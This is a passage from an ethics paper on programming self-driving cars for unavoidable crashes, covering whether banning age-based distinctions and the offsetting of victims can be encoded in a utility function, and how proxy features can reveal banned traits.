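whenever two outcomes x and x′ differ only in a banned feature. Many utility functions meet this condition, including one that simply counts deaths, so the German statute is no evidence that a single score is impossible.

The word "blinder" is more doubtful, because it suggests that the function has lost something that matters. That is true only if age belongs in the all-things-considered ranking. If everyone has an equal claim to be spared, the function without age is the correct one. Someone who thinks a child's death is the greater loss could still support the ban, because they think a manufacturer has no right to make such distinctions or that a car can't judge age reliably. They would then think the car should use the legal function even though it differs from the correct one.

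Leaving out age also means that minor property damage could decide who is hit. If hitting a child and hitting an elderly man score the same, the choice depends on the next term in the function, which could be €200 of damage to the bumper. Few people who want a car to ignore age would want that, so the designer has to put another tie-breaker, such as a random choice, ahead of the damage term.

Deleting a feature such as age from the software isn't enough to meet the condition, because other measurements can reveal it. A planner that learned from human drivers might never receive anyone's age but still respond to height or walking speed. Regulators could check for this by simulating the same crash with a child and then with an adult, and seeing whether the manoeuvre changes. But height also affects how a car injures someone, so ignoring it would make injury predictions less accurate, and using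 it might break the German commission's ban on distinctions based on physical constitution.

The reply is weaker against the ban on offsetting victims. Assigning two deaths the same number means comparing them and treating them as equal. If the ban means that neither death may count as better than, worse than or equal to the other, no function can express it, for the same reason that no function could rank one death against three people paralysed. The car would still hit someone, so the ban would have to apply to the reasons built into its software. Crash simulations couldn't detect a violation, because different reasons can lead to the same crash. If a car on Goodall's bridge brakes and hits the bus, its designers may have refused to compare the people involved, or they may have compared them and given the occupant twice the weight of everyone else.
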